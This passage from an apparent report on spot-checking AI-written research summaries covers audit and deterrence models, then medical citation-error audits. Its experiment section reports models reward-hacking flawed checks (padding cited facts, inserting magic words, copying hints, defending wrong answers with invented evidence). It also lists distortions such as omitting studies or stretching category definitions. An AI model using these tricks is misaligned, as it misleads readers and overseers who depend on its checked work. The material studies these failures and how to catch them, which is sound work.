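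Many readers impose no penalty when they find a wrong entry. They correct it and keep using the same tool. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) notes that if an audit means only "inspect and correct", there is no penalty to choose. With L at zero, the condition becomes D ≥ 1, so the summarizer loses nothing by trying to distort unless detection is certain. An AI model also has no reputation to protect in the ordinary sense. Detection changes its behaviour only if it affects the model's training or instructions, or leads people to replace the model. Deterrence also does little to reduce honest mistakes, except by making people more careful.

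False alarms limit how far a heavier penalty can substitute for more checks. If the checker wrongly accuses an honest summarizer with probability α, and the penalty is the same L, an honest summarizer loses αL on average. The condition then becomes D(G + L) ≥ G + αL. In section two's example of a reader who wrongly rejects 5% of accurate entries, six checks produced a false alarm 26% of the time. If L is four times G, that false-alarm rate raises the detection probability needed for deterrence from 20% to 41%. However large the penalty, D must be higher than α, because otherwise honest summarizers are penalized at least as often as dishonest ones.

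Raising the penalty can also lead the checker to inspect less. Agarwal and colleagues model a "solver" that answers questions and an "auditor" that decides whether to inspect each answer. At equilibrium, the share of sound answers depends only on the auditor's rewards. If the auditor gains 10 for catching a bad answer, loses 1 for every inspection and loses 2 more for inspecting a sound answer, 75% of answers are sound. Doubling the gap between the solver's reward and its punishment halves the number of inspections and leaves the 75% unchanged. Raising the auditor's reward for a catch from 10 to 20 raises the share to 86%. The equilibrium is also unstable. As the solver improves, inspecting is no longer worthwhile for the auditor, and once inspections drop, the solver benefits from bad answers again. Agarwal and colleagues therefore keep adjusting the rewards during training.

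Committing in advance to a rate of checking avoids this problem. Avenhaus shows that an inspector who credibly announces a strategy first can get full compliance in a game where the inspected side would otherwise break the rules some of the time. For the Munich trains, that would mean checking slightly more than 5% of passengers, even if nobody has dodged a fare for months. For summaries, it means checking a few entries in every summary, even when the summarizer has a long clean record.

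An experiment by Bańka and Chudziak suggests that light checking can be enough, though the results are hard to interpret. They had the language model GPT-4.1 play both a trader proposing deals and a risk manager approving them. The trader attached up to four checkable claims to a proposal, and the manager verified a random selection of them. Even with minimal checking, the manager approved few rule-breaking deals. But these approvals were consistently low at every audit rate tested, and the manager also rejected most unclear proposals that came without checkable claims. Requiring specific claims may have reduced bad approvals more than the threat of an audit did.

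### Checks without punishment

*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) considers a listener who can check very little and cannot punish a lie. In one example, a job applicant has had two jobs. The employer wants to hire only someone who did well in both, but has time to interview only one former employer. Every applicant claims to have done well in both.

If the employer tosses a fair coin to choose which job to check, an applicant who did well in both jobs always gets hired, and an applicant who did well in only one gets hired half the time. The chance of a wrong decision is therefore 0 for an applicant who was good in both jobs, ½ for one who was good only in the first and ½ for one who was good only in the second, which adds up to one. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule can make this total smaller, because an applicant with one good job can tell exactly the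 same story as the best applicant, and an employer who checks one job can expose only one of the two types who would be lying.

Another of their examples is a small version of "most studies find X". There are three facts, each equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, and the listener wants to accept the claim only if at least two are favourable. The listener can check one. The best rule is to have the speaker name two favourable facts and then check one of them at random. True claims always pass. If only one fact is favourable, the speaker names it along with an unfavourable one and passes half the time. Overall, the listener makes the wrong decision 3/16 of the time, or about 19%.

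A listener who checks one fact without first asking the speaker to name specific facts, and accepts if the checked fact is favourable, is wrong 25% of the time. The best rule without randomness has the same error rate. Making the speaker commit to specific facts therefore helps, even though the speaker lies whenever lying is advantageous, and so does keeping the choice of which fact to check unpredictable. A source table brings the same benefit on a larger scale.

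Random choice is not always necessary. In another example, two facts each have a value from 1 to 5, all combinations are equally likely, and the listener wants to accept if the values add up to at least 7. Accepting only if the speaker shows a 5 is as good as any rule, and gives the wrong decision for five of the 25 combinations. It works because a high value in one fact is good evidence of a high total. One favourable study is much weaker evidence about a set of 60 studies, particularly when the summarizer chooses which one to show.

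Glazer and Rubinstein also show that their listener has no reason to abandon the best rule after hearing the speaker. Some speakers still lie under that rule, so checking remains worthwhile, whereas the ticket inspector has no reason to check once everyone pays.

### Checking the most profitable reports

When the checker can impose penalties, it can set a different audit rate for each type of report. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study agencies that pay benefits or make loans based on what applicants report about themselves. The agency announces how often it will audit each type of report. Of the responses in which no applicant could do better by reporting something else, the applicants then choose the one that is worst for the agency.

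In the simplest example, half the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2. The penalty for falsely claiming the higher payment is 4, and an audit costs the agency 1. An applicant who qualifies for 1 but claims 2 can expect 2 − 4p, where p is the audit rate for higher claims, so telling the truth is better when p is above 25%. Just above that rate, everyone is honest and the agency's net benefit is close to 1.875. At exactly 25%, applicants who qualify for 1 are indifferent, and if they all lie, the benefit is 0.25. Small changes in the rate can make a large difference near the threshold, so a checker who is unsure how much the summarizer gains from distortion should check somewhat more than the formula requires.

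With more than two types of report, the agency does best by making every lie worth auditing about equally tempting. If a false report of type k pays pay(k) and carries a penalty pen(k), an audit rate of

(pay(k) − u) / pen(k)

leaves a liar with an average payoff of u whichever type they claim. When the penalties are equal and u is zero, the audit rate is proportional to the payoff, which is the same principle as influence-weighted sampling. In a source table that grades studies as "strong support", "weak support" or "no support", the strong entries should get the most checks and the last group none. Doubling the penalties lets the agency halve its audits without changing anyone's behaviour.

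Das and colleagues find that when audits are expensive and few people would lie, the agency can do better by paying some false claims than by deterring every lie. Their model assumes that an audit always reveals a false report, and they leave noisy or partial verification as an open problem. That problem applies to readers who overlook errors or check only a few of a summary's many entries, because they may miss that a summary is wrong.

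### Distortions that leave every entry accurate

Weighted sampling and penalties discourage misreporting, but an optimizing summarizer has other ways to reach the same conclusion. For example, it can leave out 90 studies, as in version B, without risk if the reader checks only the listed sources.

This changes which distortion benefits the summarizer most. With 12 uniform checks and a loss, if caught, of four times the gain G, misreporting 12 studies has an average payoff of 0.07G − 0.93 × 4G, a loss of about 3.7G. Omitting studies has a payoff of G. More checks of the listed sources, or heavier penalties for misreporting, widen the difference.

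A summarizer can also distort the result through its *category definitions*. The example has so far assumed that everyone agrees on what counts as support. Suppose instead that 30 of the 60 trials found that patients felt better, 12 found an improvement only in a blood test, and 18 found no benefit. If support means that patients felt better, 30 trials support the treatment, which is not a majority. If it means an improvement on any measure, the count is 42 to 18. The broader definition has the same effect as the 12 misreported studies in version A, even though each entry matches its study.

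A summarizer can also add an "inconclusive" category. If 24 of 60 studies support a treatment, 16 do not, and the summarizer calls the other 20 inconclusive, it can write that 60% of the studies with a clear result support the treatment, even though only 40% of all the studies do. Calling an unfavourable study inconclusive is often easier to defend than calling it favourable.

*Wording*, as in version C, may be the cheapest route, since it requires no change to the table at all.

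The reader can respond by dividing the checks among the kinds of distortion, so that any of them can be caught. Suppose the reader has time to check 12 studies and has found a representative set of unlisted ones through an independent search. The next table shows the chance of catching each version when the first group is drawn from the supporting entries. The reader flags omission if at most two of six unlisted studies, or five of 12, support the treatment.

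| Supporting entries checked | Unlisted studies checked | Version A: misreporting | Version B: omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 99% | 0% |
| 6 | 6 | 89% | 91% |
| 0 | 12 | 0% | 99% |

A summarizer who knows the plan will choose the weaker column, so the even split is by far the best of the three. It does produce some false alarms, because even if the unlisted studies were like the listed ones, checking six of them would trigger the alarm about 6% of the time. The search also takes time, which the table does not include.

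To catch distortion in definitions or wording, the reader can write down what should count as support before looking at the table, then check whether each study supports the headline as worded, as well as whether its entry is accurate. Under the stricter definition, 12 of the 42 supporting entries don't qualify, so six checks find at least one of them 89% of the time. In version C, if all the supporting trials enrolled only patients with severe disease, the reader needs to open only one to see that it doesn't justify treating everyone.

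This question is harder to answer than whether an entry is accurate, and it leads to more disputes. Asking it also fails to reveal overstatement that comes from combining studies, as in the AI report about three techniques for saving computation.

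## Training experiments with partial or flawed checks

In theory, an optimizing summarizer moves its errors to wherever the check is weakest. Several research groups have tested whether AI models do this by training them against checks with known flaws. The tasks were mostly arithmetic, programming and explaining decisions rather than summarizing research, but the experiments show which flaws a model learns to exploit and how much an occasional stricter check helps.

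Most of the experiments use *reinforcement learning*. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a check scores each one. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. *Reward hacking* means learning to score well without doing the task properly.

### Human judges with little time

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied two models with about 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program. In a pilot study, people judging programs wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests each, so the researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests available.

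People approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work after the training, although accuracy had barely changed. They accepted wrong answers to the reading questions about 24 points more often and incorrect programs 18 points more often. The question-answering model had learned to defend wrong answers with invented or cherry-picked evidence.

Later work has weakened this result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious bugs in the code. For example, the software cut off long inputs, including about 35% of the programming prompts. A model that can't see the whole problem has little chance of learning to answer correctly, so it can mainly learn to persuade. They re-ran one of the two question-answering experiments with a newer model and a more realistic set-up, and the reward hacking disappeared.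 When they also fixed the bugs, training appeared to improve accuracy greatly. They didn't re-run the programming experiment.

### A check that rewards padding

More recent experiments use tasks for which a computer can calculate the true score of every answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used software rules that allow or block an action based on ten facts, such as the user's role and the tool requested. The model had to explain each decision by naming the facts it depended on. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of facts, so a program can work out exactly which facts mattered.

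The true score combines *precision*, the share of the cited facts that mattered, with *recall*, the share of the necessary facts that the model cited. A more lenient check tested only whether the cited facts were enough to determine the decision, so citing extra facts never lowers that score. If three facts matter and the model cites those three plus five others, it gets full marks on the lenient check, but its precision is 3/8 and its combined score is about 0.55.

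Arunkumar and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters against the lenient check for 150 steps. On rules it had not seen in training, its score on that check reached 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Two models trained instead on the exact score reached 0.838 and 0.905. Under the lenient check, the model learned to pad its explanations by citing more facts. The average number rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in another. The explanations did not get longer, so a word limit would not have prevented the padding.

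A model could exploit a check on a summary's citations in the same way. If a checker tests only whether the cited studies include enough support for a sentence, it never penalizes extra citations, so a model could learn to cite ten studies for a sentence that only three of them support. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend adding a precision term, which for a summary would penalize irrelevant citations.

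It is uncertain how much the lenient check lowers the true score. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different software, models and settings, the check lowered the true score in all ten runs, but only by 0.017 to 0.096 compared with training on the exact score. The drop in the original experiment was 0.218, and they could not explain the difference. In one case, starting from a better-trained model increased the drop from 0.017 to 0.087, so a weak model may be unable to exploit a flaw that a stronger one can.

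### Random and predictable errors

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared checks that make random mistakes with checks that make the same mistake every time. They trained models with 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Training with an exact check raised the models' accuracy from about 20% to about 90%.

Random mistakes in the check slowed learning but hardly changed the final result. Suppose a check passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, whatever they look like. Right answers then get an average reward of 0.9, and wrong ones get 0.2. The difference is smaller than with a perfect check, but it still favours right answers, and no kind of wrong answer does better than another.

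A check with a predictable flaw always gives full marks to one kind of wrong answer. When the check passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off below the level reached with an exact check. When the word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero, and the models started writing imitation code followed by an invented output. The outcome depended largely on what else the models tended to write along with the word.

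The check's initial error rate did not reliably predict how much it would hurt accuracy. Accuracy levelled off when the check accepted answers close to the right one. A check that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer let through fewer wrong answers, but accuracy ended up lower, probably because the models learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

Predictable rejections did less harm. When the check rejected every correct answer written in English, both models still learned to do the sums. The smaller model learned to answer in Chinese, while the larger one added repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language of its answers.

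Arunkumar and colleagues made their check misread each of the ten facts with a fixed probability, and found that such random mistakes can be harmful. The next table compares some of their checks. The true score was 0.731 before training, and cells with two numbers show results from two runs.

| Check used in training | True score after training | Check's score minus true score, during training |
|---|---|---|
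| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 0 |
| Lenient | 0.667, 0.639 | +0.46, +0.56 |
| Misreads 5% of facts at random | 0.821 | −0.03 |
| Misreads 15% of facts at random | 0.678, 0.648 | −0.15, −0.16 |
| Misreads 30% of facts at random | 0.641 | −0.20 |
| Lacks one of the rules | 0.875, 0.840 | −0.31, −0.38 |
| AI judge | 0.865 | +0.04 |

A noisy check that misread 30% of the facts did about as much damage as the lenient check. With ten facts, even a 15% error rate means the check misreads at least one in 80% of explanations. A developer would see different scores from the two checks, though. The noisy check's scores were lower than the true ones, while the lenient check gave nearly full marks to a model that was getting worse.

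The check that lacked a rule shows that a check can give inaccurate scores and still do little harm. Training compares answers, so correct ranking matters most. Arunkumar and colleagues measured this before training by giving each check pairs of explanations whose true scores they knew. The lenient check ranked the worse explanation higher 21% of the time. A check that scored only whether the final decision was right did so 50% of the time, no better than chance. Almost every answer soon passed that check, so 137 of the 150 training steps had nothing to compare.

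At the same rate of ranking errors, checks that scored too generously did 2.3 times as much damage as checks that scored too harshly. In the repeat experiments, the ratio was 3.2, with an uncertainty range of 1.0 to 10.5. Someone designing a spot-check could first run a similar test by writing pairs of summaries with known errors and counting how often the check scores the worse one higher.

Drawing sources at random also makes a checker's mistakes less predictable. A checker who always reads the free-to-read papers keeps missing the same kind of error. But random sampling doesn't help catch errors that readers regularly overlook in the papers they do open. If vague entries such as "broadly supportive" usually pass, a model could learn to write them.

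### Mistakes that pass everywhere

Whether training reinforces a mistake also depends on how many problems the check accepts it for. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny network of 101,706 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplications. For each problem, the check accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. In some runs each problem had its own wrong answer, and in others all 64 had the same one. The check's overall error rate was the same in both cases.

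Before training, about 13% of the rewarded answers were wrong. When each problem had its own wrong answer, training cut this share to 2.5% and accuracy reached 97%. When all the problems shared the same wrong answer, the share averaged 16% after training and accuracy reached only 84%. The 16% is uncertain because one of the ten runs went badly wrong, and the median was 11%. But with a higher learning rate, the shared wrong answer became far more common in all ten runs, while the separate wrong answers still became rarer.

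The network uses the same parameters for every problem. If only one problem rewards the answer "17", training on the others penalises it and makes it less likely everywhere. If they all reward it, no penalty offsets the reward. To test this explanation, Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, and the effect disappeared.

They also tested two repairs to a check that accepted both kinds of mistake. One made the check reject the shared wrong answer, and the other made it reject the separate ones. Both repairs eliminated the same number of accepted errors, but accuracy was 8 percentage points higher after rejecting the shared answer, or 38 points with the faster learning rate. The check's own scores didn't reveal this difference, since they stayed above 0.97 after either repair.

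A check may miss a summarizer's misreading of a table in one odd paper, but the same habit will probably fail the check on other papers. If checkers read only abstracts, however, a summarizer that repeats the optimistic last sentence of every abstract will pass on every topic, and training could strengthen that habit. This is an inference from experiments on multiplication problems, but it suggests fixing a check's general blind spots before its isolated ones.

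### Auditing some of the accepted answers

If a check has a predictable flaw, an occasional accurate check may limit the damage. Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed check with an exact one every tenth training step. This largely fixed the runs in which accuracy had levelled off. In a run where accuracy had collapsed, an exact check every tenth step only delayed the collapse, but one every second step prevented it. The models usually kept their trick for passing the flawed check, such as including the magic word, but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

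In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) tested random audits of individual answers. A model with 0.5 billion parameters had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the check covered only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint that was right about those two digits and wrong about the earlier ones, so the model could pass by copying the hint.

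Ordinary training produced a model whose answers passed the check 99.4% of the time but were correct 2.2% of the time. The researchers then added audits that revealed whether an accepted answer was completely right. Auditing every accepted answer raised accuracy to 97.2%, and auditing each one with a probability of one in four raised it to 95.2%.

The audits lowered the scores of wrong answers and also guided a correction to the model. At each step, the method works out how to change the model so that the errors found by the audits become less likely, then removes the part of that change that would alter the overall pass rate. The correction can therefore shift the model from wrong answers that pass to right answers that pass, without making it fail more often. The audits were always accurate. The model also had some correct behaviour to reinforce, because 30% of the examples used to prepare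 it were correct answers.

Moya and colleagues also prove that the flawed check alone cannot provide this information. The check could accept exactly the same answers in two worlds, one where all of those answers are right and one where some are wrong. The model would see the same problems, give the same answers and get the same scores in both, so the training records would be identical. No method that uses only those records can distinguish the two worlds, however many records it collects.

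Random audits don't always work this well. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) tested several ways of auditing on two programming tasks. Random audits failed to bring reward hacking close to zero, while targeted audits with the same budget and penalty succeeded with fewer audits.

The targeted method starts with the problems on which the fewest answers pass the quick check. Training rewards an answer for beating its group's average, so a hack is rewarded most when the other answers fail. If passing scores 1 and failing scores 0, a lone passing answer in a group of eight is 0.875 above the average of 1/8. If seven pass, each is only 0.125 above average. Catching a lone hack therefore prevents a much larger training update toward hacking. The method resembles sampling sources in proportion to their influence, except that the weight is how much training rewards the error.

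A simple calculation also shows why hard problems need more auditing. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds with probability h and earns 1 when it does. A shortcut always passes the cheap check and earns 1, unless an audit catches it, which happens with probability ρ and costs a penalty L. The shortcut's average reward is 1 − ρ(1 + L), so honesty pays better only if

ρ(1 + L) > 1 − h

With audits of one answer in four, a penalty of 1 is enough when honest attempts succeed more than half the time. If they succeed only 10% of the time, the penalty has to be above 2.6. Writing an accurate account of 60 papers is hard, so a summarizer may need stronger incentives than a model that only has to copy digits correctly.

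Raising the penalty to make up for rare audits can leave a model less accurate. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* tested two corrections that give the right result on average despite incomplete auditing. Both reduced hacking, but the models ended up 6 to 12 percentage points less accurate than those trained with targeted audits. The paper attributes part of the gap to randomness in the training updates. A rare, heavy penalty can make learning more erratic than a frequent, light one, even when the average effect is the same.

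### Training the auditor as well

The checks in these experiments don't improve as the model learns to get round them. Agarwal and colleagues, whose model of the incentives between a solver and an auditor was discussed earlier, instead trained the two together. Both started as copies of a 7-billion-parameter programming model. The solver could write a program or decline to answer. The auditor could then write one test that it predicted the program would fail, or let the program through. After each round, a controller chose among eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had worked well on separate problems.

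The researchers count a wrong program as a hallucination. Training with the adaptive method reduced the solver's hallucination rate from 61.9% to 28.6%. That final rate was 52% lower than the 59.8% reached by the best comparison method, which trained both models with fixed rewards. Training the solver alone for the same total number of steps left the rate at 62.2%.

Part of the improvement came from declining to answer. On a separate set of 400 programming problems, the adaptive method had a hallucination rate of 56.75%, compared with 84% for a solver trained with simple fixed rewards, but it declined so often that it solved fewer problems overall. The results come from one training run per method. The rewards also depended on established tests of whether the program worked, so they were never based on the auditor's judgment alone.

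In a source table, a summarizer can decline by entering something like "could not determine". Rewarding this more than a wrong entry may reduce errors, but too large a reward would encourage the summarizer to use it everywhere. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver alone and rewarded it for declining, it ended up answering almost nothing.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) strengthens the check by having a second model criticise the first model's solution. The first model replies, and then an AI judge decides. The judge therefore has a specific objection to consider, which is easier than looking for errors without guidance.

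### Why deterrence and detection can disagree

Two studies by Bańka and Chudziak seem to support opposite conclusions about light checking. In their trading experiment, the risk manager audited 30% of the proposals. Of the approved proposals, 0.6% broke the rules when each audit checked one of four possible claims at random, and 1.0% did when it checked all four, a difference small enough to be chance. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, however, five checks missed both false claims in an 80-claim document 88% of the time.

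In the trading experiment, the trader could respond to the audits, so the threat of a check could prevent some false claims. The document simulation fixed the number of false claims in advance, so checks could find errors but not prevent them.

In the earlier formula for how likely a document that passes is to be reliable, detection lowers q, the chance that a bad document passes, while deterrence raises p, the share of documents that are reliable to begin with. With q at 0.88, a pass raises a 50% probability by only three points. If the threat of checking had already raised p to 99%, a document that passed would be 99.1% likely to be reliable. The pass adds very little in either case, but in the second the threat of checking has made nearly all the documents reliable. By the deterrence condition derived earlier, a 12% chance of detection can be enough if the writer would lose at least about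 seven times as much by getting caught as they would gain from an undetected distortion.

The trading experiment may not show deterrence, since rule-breaking approvals were rare even without audits. The agents also followed written instructions and were not trained on the outcomes of audits. About 26% of the four-claim audits found a problem, but the single-claim audits found none. If the problems were individual false claims, checking one of the four at random should have found one at least 6.5% of the time. The single-claim audits would also have found nothing if the agents facing them were always honest, but it would be strange for one check to deter dishonesty more than four. Perhaps many of the problems were contradictions between claims, which can't be found by checking a single claim.

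Moya and colleagues provide better evidence because they used an exact check to measure all the model's test answers, not just the audited ones. Auditing one answer in four leaves a 75% chance of missing any particular wrong answer, which is poor protection for someone relying on that answer. But the audits worked very well as a training signal, because the model had repeated opportunities to take the same shortcut. A shortcut that appears in 20 accepted answers has only a 0.3% chance of escaping every audit.

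When a user finds an error by checking a finished AI tool's summary, the discovery doesn't improve the tool's next summary unless it leads to a change in the tool.

When checks find fewer errors, the summarizer may be making fewer, or its errors may have shifted to places the checks don't cover. Telling these apart requires checking at least some summaries more thoroughly, including searching for missing studies.

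### What carries over to summaries of many sources

No published experiment appears to have trained a model to summarize dozens of sources by checking its summaries against a random few of them. The closest is probably *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025), which trained models, including one with 0.5 billion parameters, to write summaries. One task was to write a paragraph of about five sentences from the abstracts of scientific papers, citing every paper. Just over half of the test cases for this task had two to four sources, and most cases in the other main dataset had two. A checker can read all the sources when there are so few. The instruction to cite every paper also leaves little room for cherry-picking.

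The proof by Moya and colleagues applies best here because it doesn't depend on the task or the size of the model. If the reward depends only on whether the listed sources match their entries, training cannot teach the summarizer to prefer a complete table to an accurate one that leaves out 90 studies. Teaching that preference requires a reward based on something else, such as an independent search.

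The difference between random and predictable errors probably carries over too, since it follows from how training compares answers, but the numbers probably don't. Arunkumar and colleagues could not reproduce the size of their own effect with different software, and none of the models in these experiments had more than about 8 billion parameters. The audits were also nearly always accurate, whereas people reading scientific papers overlook some errors and object to some sound entries.

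If a checker finds one wrong entry in a table of 60 and lowers the score of the whole summary, training makes everything in it less likely, including the accurate entries. This problem hardly comes up with a single sum or program. Scoring each checked entry separately would give the model more precise feedback. But a false overall claim about "most studies" needs its own penalty, because it can be wrong even when every entry is right.

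Researchers could test this directly on topics where earlier reviewers have collected and classified the studies. They could train a summarizer with rewards based on a few random checks of its source table, then compare every entry, the list of sources and the wording of the conclusion with the known literature. If the theory is right, misreporting should become rarer, but omissions and overstatement should not, and they might get worse.

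## Audits of reviews written by people

A reader who finds one wrong entry among six needs to know how often human reviewers make similar mistakes to judge whether the summarizer is unusually careless. Medical researchers have the best figures because they have been checking each other's citations since the 1980s.

### Wrong citations in medical journals

In a typical audit, researchers pick references from published articles, usually at random, and judge whether each source supports the sentence that cites it. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, combined 28 of these audits, covering 7,321 references. They estimated that 25.4% of references involved an error and 11.9% involved a major error.

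A *major* error means that the source doesn't support the claim at all. One article, for a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome, cited sources that never mentioned the condition. A *minor* error leaves the claim roughly intact, as when an article referred to "42 patients" but its source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Many auditors also object when an author cites a review article for a finding that someone else first reported.

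Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, updated the estimate with 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations. They found an error rate of 16.9%, with 8.0% major errors. The drop from the earlier estimate comes from a change in method, not from more accurate quotation. Many audits had divided the number of errors by the number of references, but articles cite the average reference 1.56 times. Baethge and Jergas instead divided by an estimate of the number of quotations. When they recalculated the original 28 studies this way, the rate fell from 25.4% to 17.0%. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* had already made a similar correction and arrived at 14.5%.

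The correction may be too large. The 22 studies that needed it had an average error rate of 12.7%, compared with 21.5% for the other 24. Without it, their average would be about 20%, so the true rate could be closer to one in five than one in six.

Baethge and Jergas found no trend in quotation errors over four decades, but within their margin of error, the odds of a wrong quotation could have fallen by about a quarter or risen by about a fifth per decade.

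The figure for major errors is probably more reliable than the total. Agreement between pairs of raters averaged 0.73 in the studies that measured it, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But in a study that separated major from minor errors, agreement on minor ones was only 0.26. Error rates also vary widely between studies, and Baethge and Jergas expect a new study to find a rate between 5% and 46%.

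If 8% of entries were seriously wrong, a list of 60 sources would contain about five serious errors, and a reader who checked six sources would have a 39% chance of finding at least one. If minor errors are included, the error rate rises to 17% and the chance to 67%, so finding one error in six checks is ordinary for published medical writing. The average medical article would fail the rule of thumb that Claude gave Lahlou and colleagues, which required 90% of sampled citations to be accurate. But five serious errors would not overturn a count of 42 to 18, even if all five were in the supporting column.

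These figures are less useful as a baseline for skew because neither meta-analysis measured whether the errors made the authors' claims look stronger or weaker.

### Two trials from each meta-analysis

A *meta-analysis* combines the results of several studies into one estimate, so it resembles a claim like "most studies find X" more than a single citation does. An auditor can also correct errors in its data and see whether the conclusion changes.

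Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues checked 27 meta-analyses in *Data extraction errors in meta-analyses that use standardized mean differences* (*JAMA*, 2007). They picked two trials at random from each and recalculated those trials' results from the original reports. The standardized mean difference is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. It lets reviewers combine trials that used different scales.

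In 17 of the 27 meta-analyses (63%), the reviewers had made an error with at least one of the two trials. In 10 (37%), a result or its confidence interval was off by at least 0.1, a large error when many common treatments have effects of 0.1 to 0.5. In four, the result was off by 0.6 or more. Reviewers had used the wrong patient counts, averages or standard deviations, and some had reversed the sign of the effect.

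Gøtzsche and colleagues then checked every trial in the ten meta-analyses with the larger errors and recalculated the combined results. Seven of the ten were wrong. One of these led to a retraction, and in two a statistically significant effect appeared or disappeared. At least 7 of the 27 meta-analyses (26%) therefore had a wrong combined result. The true number could be higher, since the researchers did not fully recheck those that had passed the 0.1 test.

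*Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, a review of such audits, misreports a source here. It applies the 70% to all the meta-analyses with any error, which would give 12 wrong results instead of seven. Reading the original paper's abstract is enough to catch the mistake.

Two checks are very few for judging a single review. In version A of our example, they would find an error only 36% of the time. If one trial in a set of ten were wrong, they would find it 20% of the time. If both checks are clean, the reader can be 95% confident only that no more than 78% of the trials are wrong.

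Double counting is even harder to catch by spot-checking. If reviewers have listed one trial twice among ten entries, a random check of two entries will include both copies only one time in 45.

Across all 27 meta-analyses, however, the researchers made 54 checks, enough to draw some conclusions about the field. If only 5% of trials had been wrong, 54 random checks would have found at least one error 94% of the time. The researchers found at least one error in 17 of the 27 pairs, so between 17 and 34 of the 54 trials were wrong, or 31% to 63%.

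A failed check was also good evidence that a meta-analysis's overall result was wrong, since this was true of seven of the ten with larger errors. A pass was much weaker evidence that the result was right, because two checks easily miss the errors.

Some mismatches are not mistakes. A trial may report several scales at several times, and two careful people can choose different ones.

### How often the errors change the conclusion

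Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events*, checked 201 reviews of the side effects of treatments, containing 829 meta-analyses. They compared the reviews' figures for 10,386 trials with journal articles, a trial registry and company websites, and could not reproduce the figures for 1,762 trials (17.0%). Such trials appeared in 67% of the meta-analyses and 85% of the reviews.

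About half of these errors were wrong numbers. In one case, a reviewer recorded 482 patients with heart failure when the trial reported 68; 482 was the number of patients who had stopped treatment because of its toxic effects. Xu and colleagues could not trace the source of another 30%, so some of those figures may have been right.

Most of the reviews (83%) reported that two people had extracted the data. Those that reported a second extractor or checker did not have clearly fewer errors, but the estimate was too imprecise to show that a second person makes no difference.

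Errors were somewhat concentrated in particular meta-analyses. If they had occurred independently across trials, a meta-analysis of average size, with 12 or 13 trials, would have had about a 90% chance of containing at least one, but only 67% of the meta-analyses did. This concentration makes a spot check more useful, because an error in one trial is a reason to suspect the others in the same meta-analysis.

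To see how much the errors mattered, Xu and colleagues recalculated 288 meta-analyses that contained errors they could correct. The direction of the effect changed in 10 of them (3.5%), and its statistical significance changed in 19 (6.6%). If those rates held for every meta-analysis with errors, about 2% of all 829 would have reported the wrong direction, and about 4% would have been wrong about statistical significance.

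Smaller audits also found many errors and few changed conclusions. *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews* cites an audit that found errors in 20 of 34 Cochrane reviews. *Frequency of data extraction errors* reports that those errors changed the numerical results but none of the reviews' conclusions. The case study itself compared three reviews of hip replacement that covered the same eight studies. Depending on the review and the outcome, 8% to 42% of the data differed from the researchers' own extraction, but the combined relative risks differed by only 0.01 to 0.05.

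One reason conclusions usually survive is that errors in different directions partly cancel out. Xu and colleagues provide the best baseline for this because they recorded which way each result moved after correction. The results are ratios, and a higher ratio means the side effect was more common with the treatment.

| Change after correction | Ratio rose | Ratio fell |
|---|---|---|
| Any change | 137 | 151 |
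| At least 20% | 26 | 11 |
| At least 50% | 9 | 4 |
| Effect changed direction | 2 | 8 |

The overall split of 137 to 151 could easily be due to chance. The larger corrections mostly raised the ratio, which suggests that the bigger errors had made treatments look safer than they were. But percentages exaggerate this pattern. Correcting a ratio from 1 to 2 is a 100% increase, while correcting it from 2 to 1 is only a 50% decrease, so errors that hide harm reach the 20% and 50% thresholds more easily. The ten changes of direction mostly went the other way, from harm to benefit. Overall, there is little sign that reviewers' errors consistently favour one side.

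Even an honest mistake can distort results in one direction. *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* examined 20 highly cited meta-analyses in strength and conditioning research. Five contained effects greater than 3.0, which is enormous for effects measured in standard deviations. Of the 22 such effects, 13 arose because the reviewers had divided by the standard error instead of the standard deviation. This mistake can only make an effect look larger, because the standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. In a group of 25, the effect looks five times as large.

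A repeated mistake like this could look like bias in the earlier test for skew. A reader who finds several errors in the same direction should check whether they share a cause.

### Thirty-two statements about climate impacts

In January 2010, two errors came to light in a 2007 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body that assesses climate research for governments. The report stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035 and that 55% of the Netherlands was below sea level. The Dutch parliament asked for an investigation, and the environment minister assigned it to the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency (PBL).

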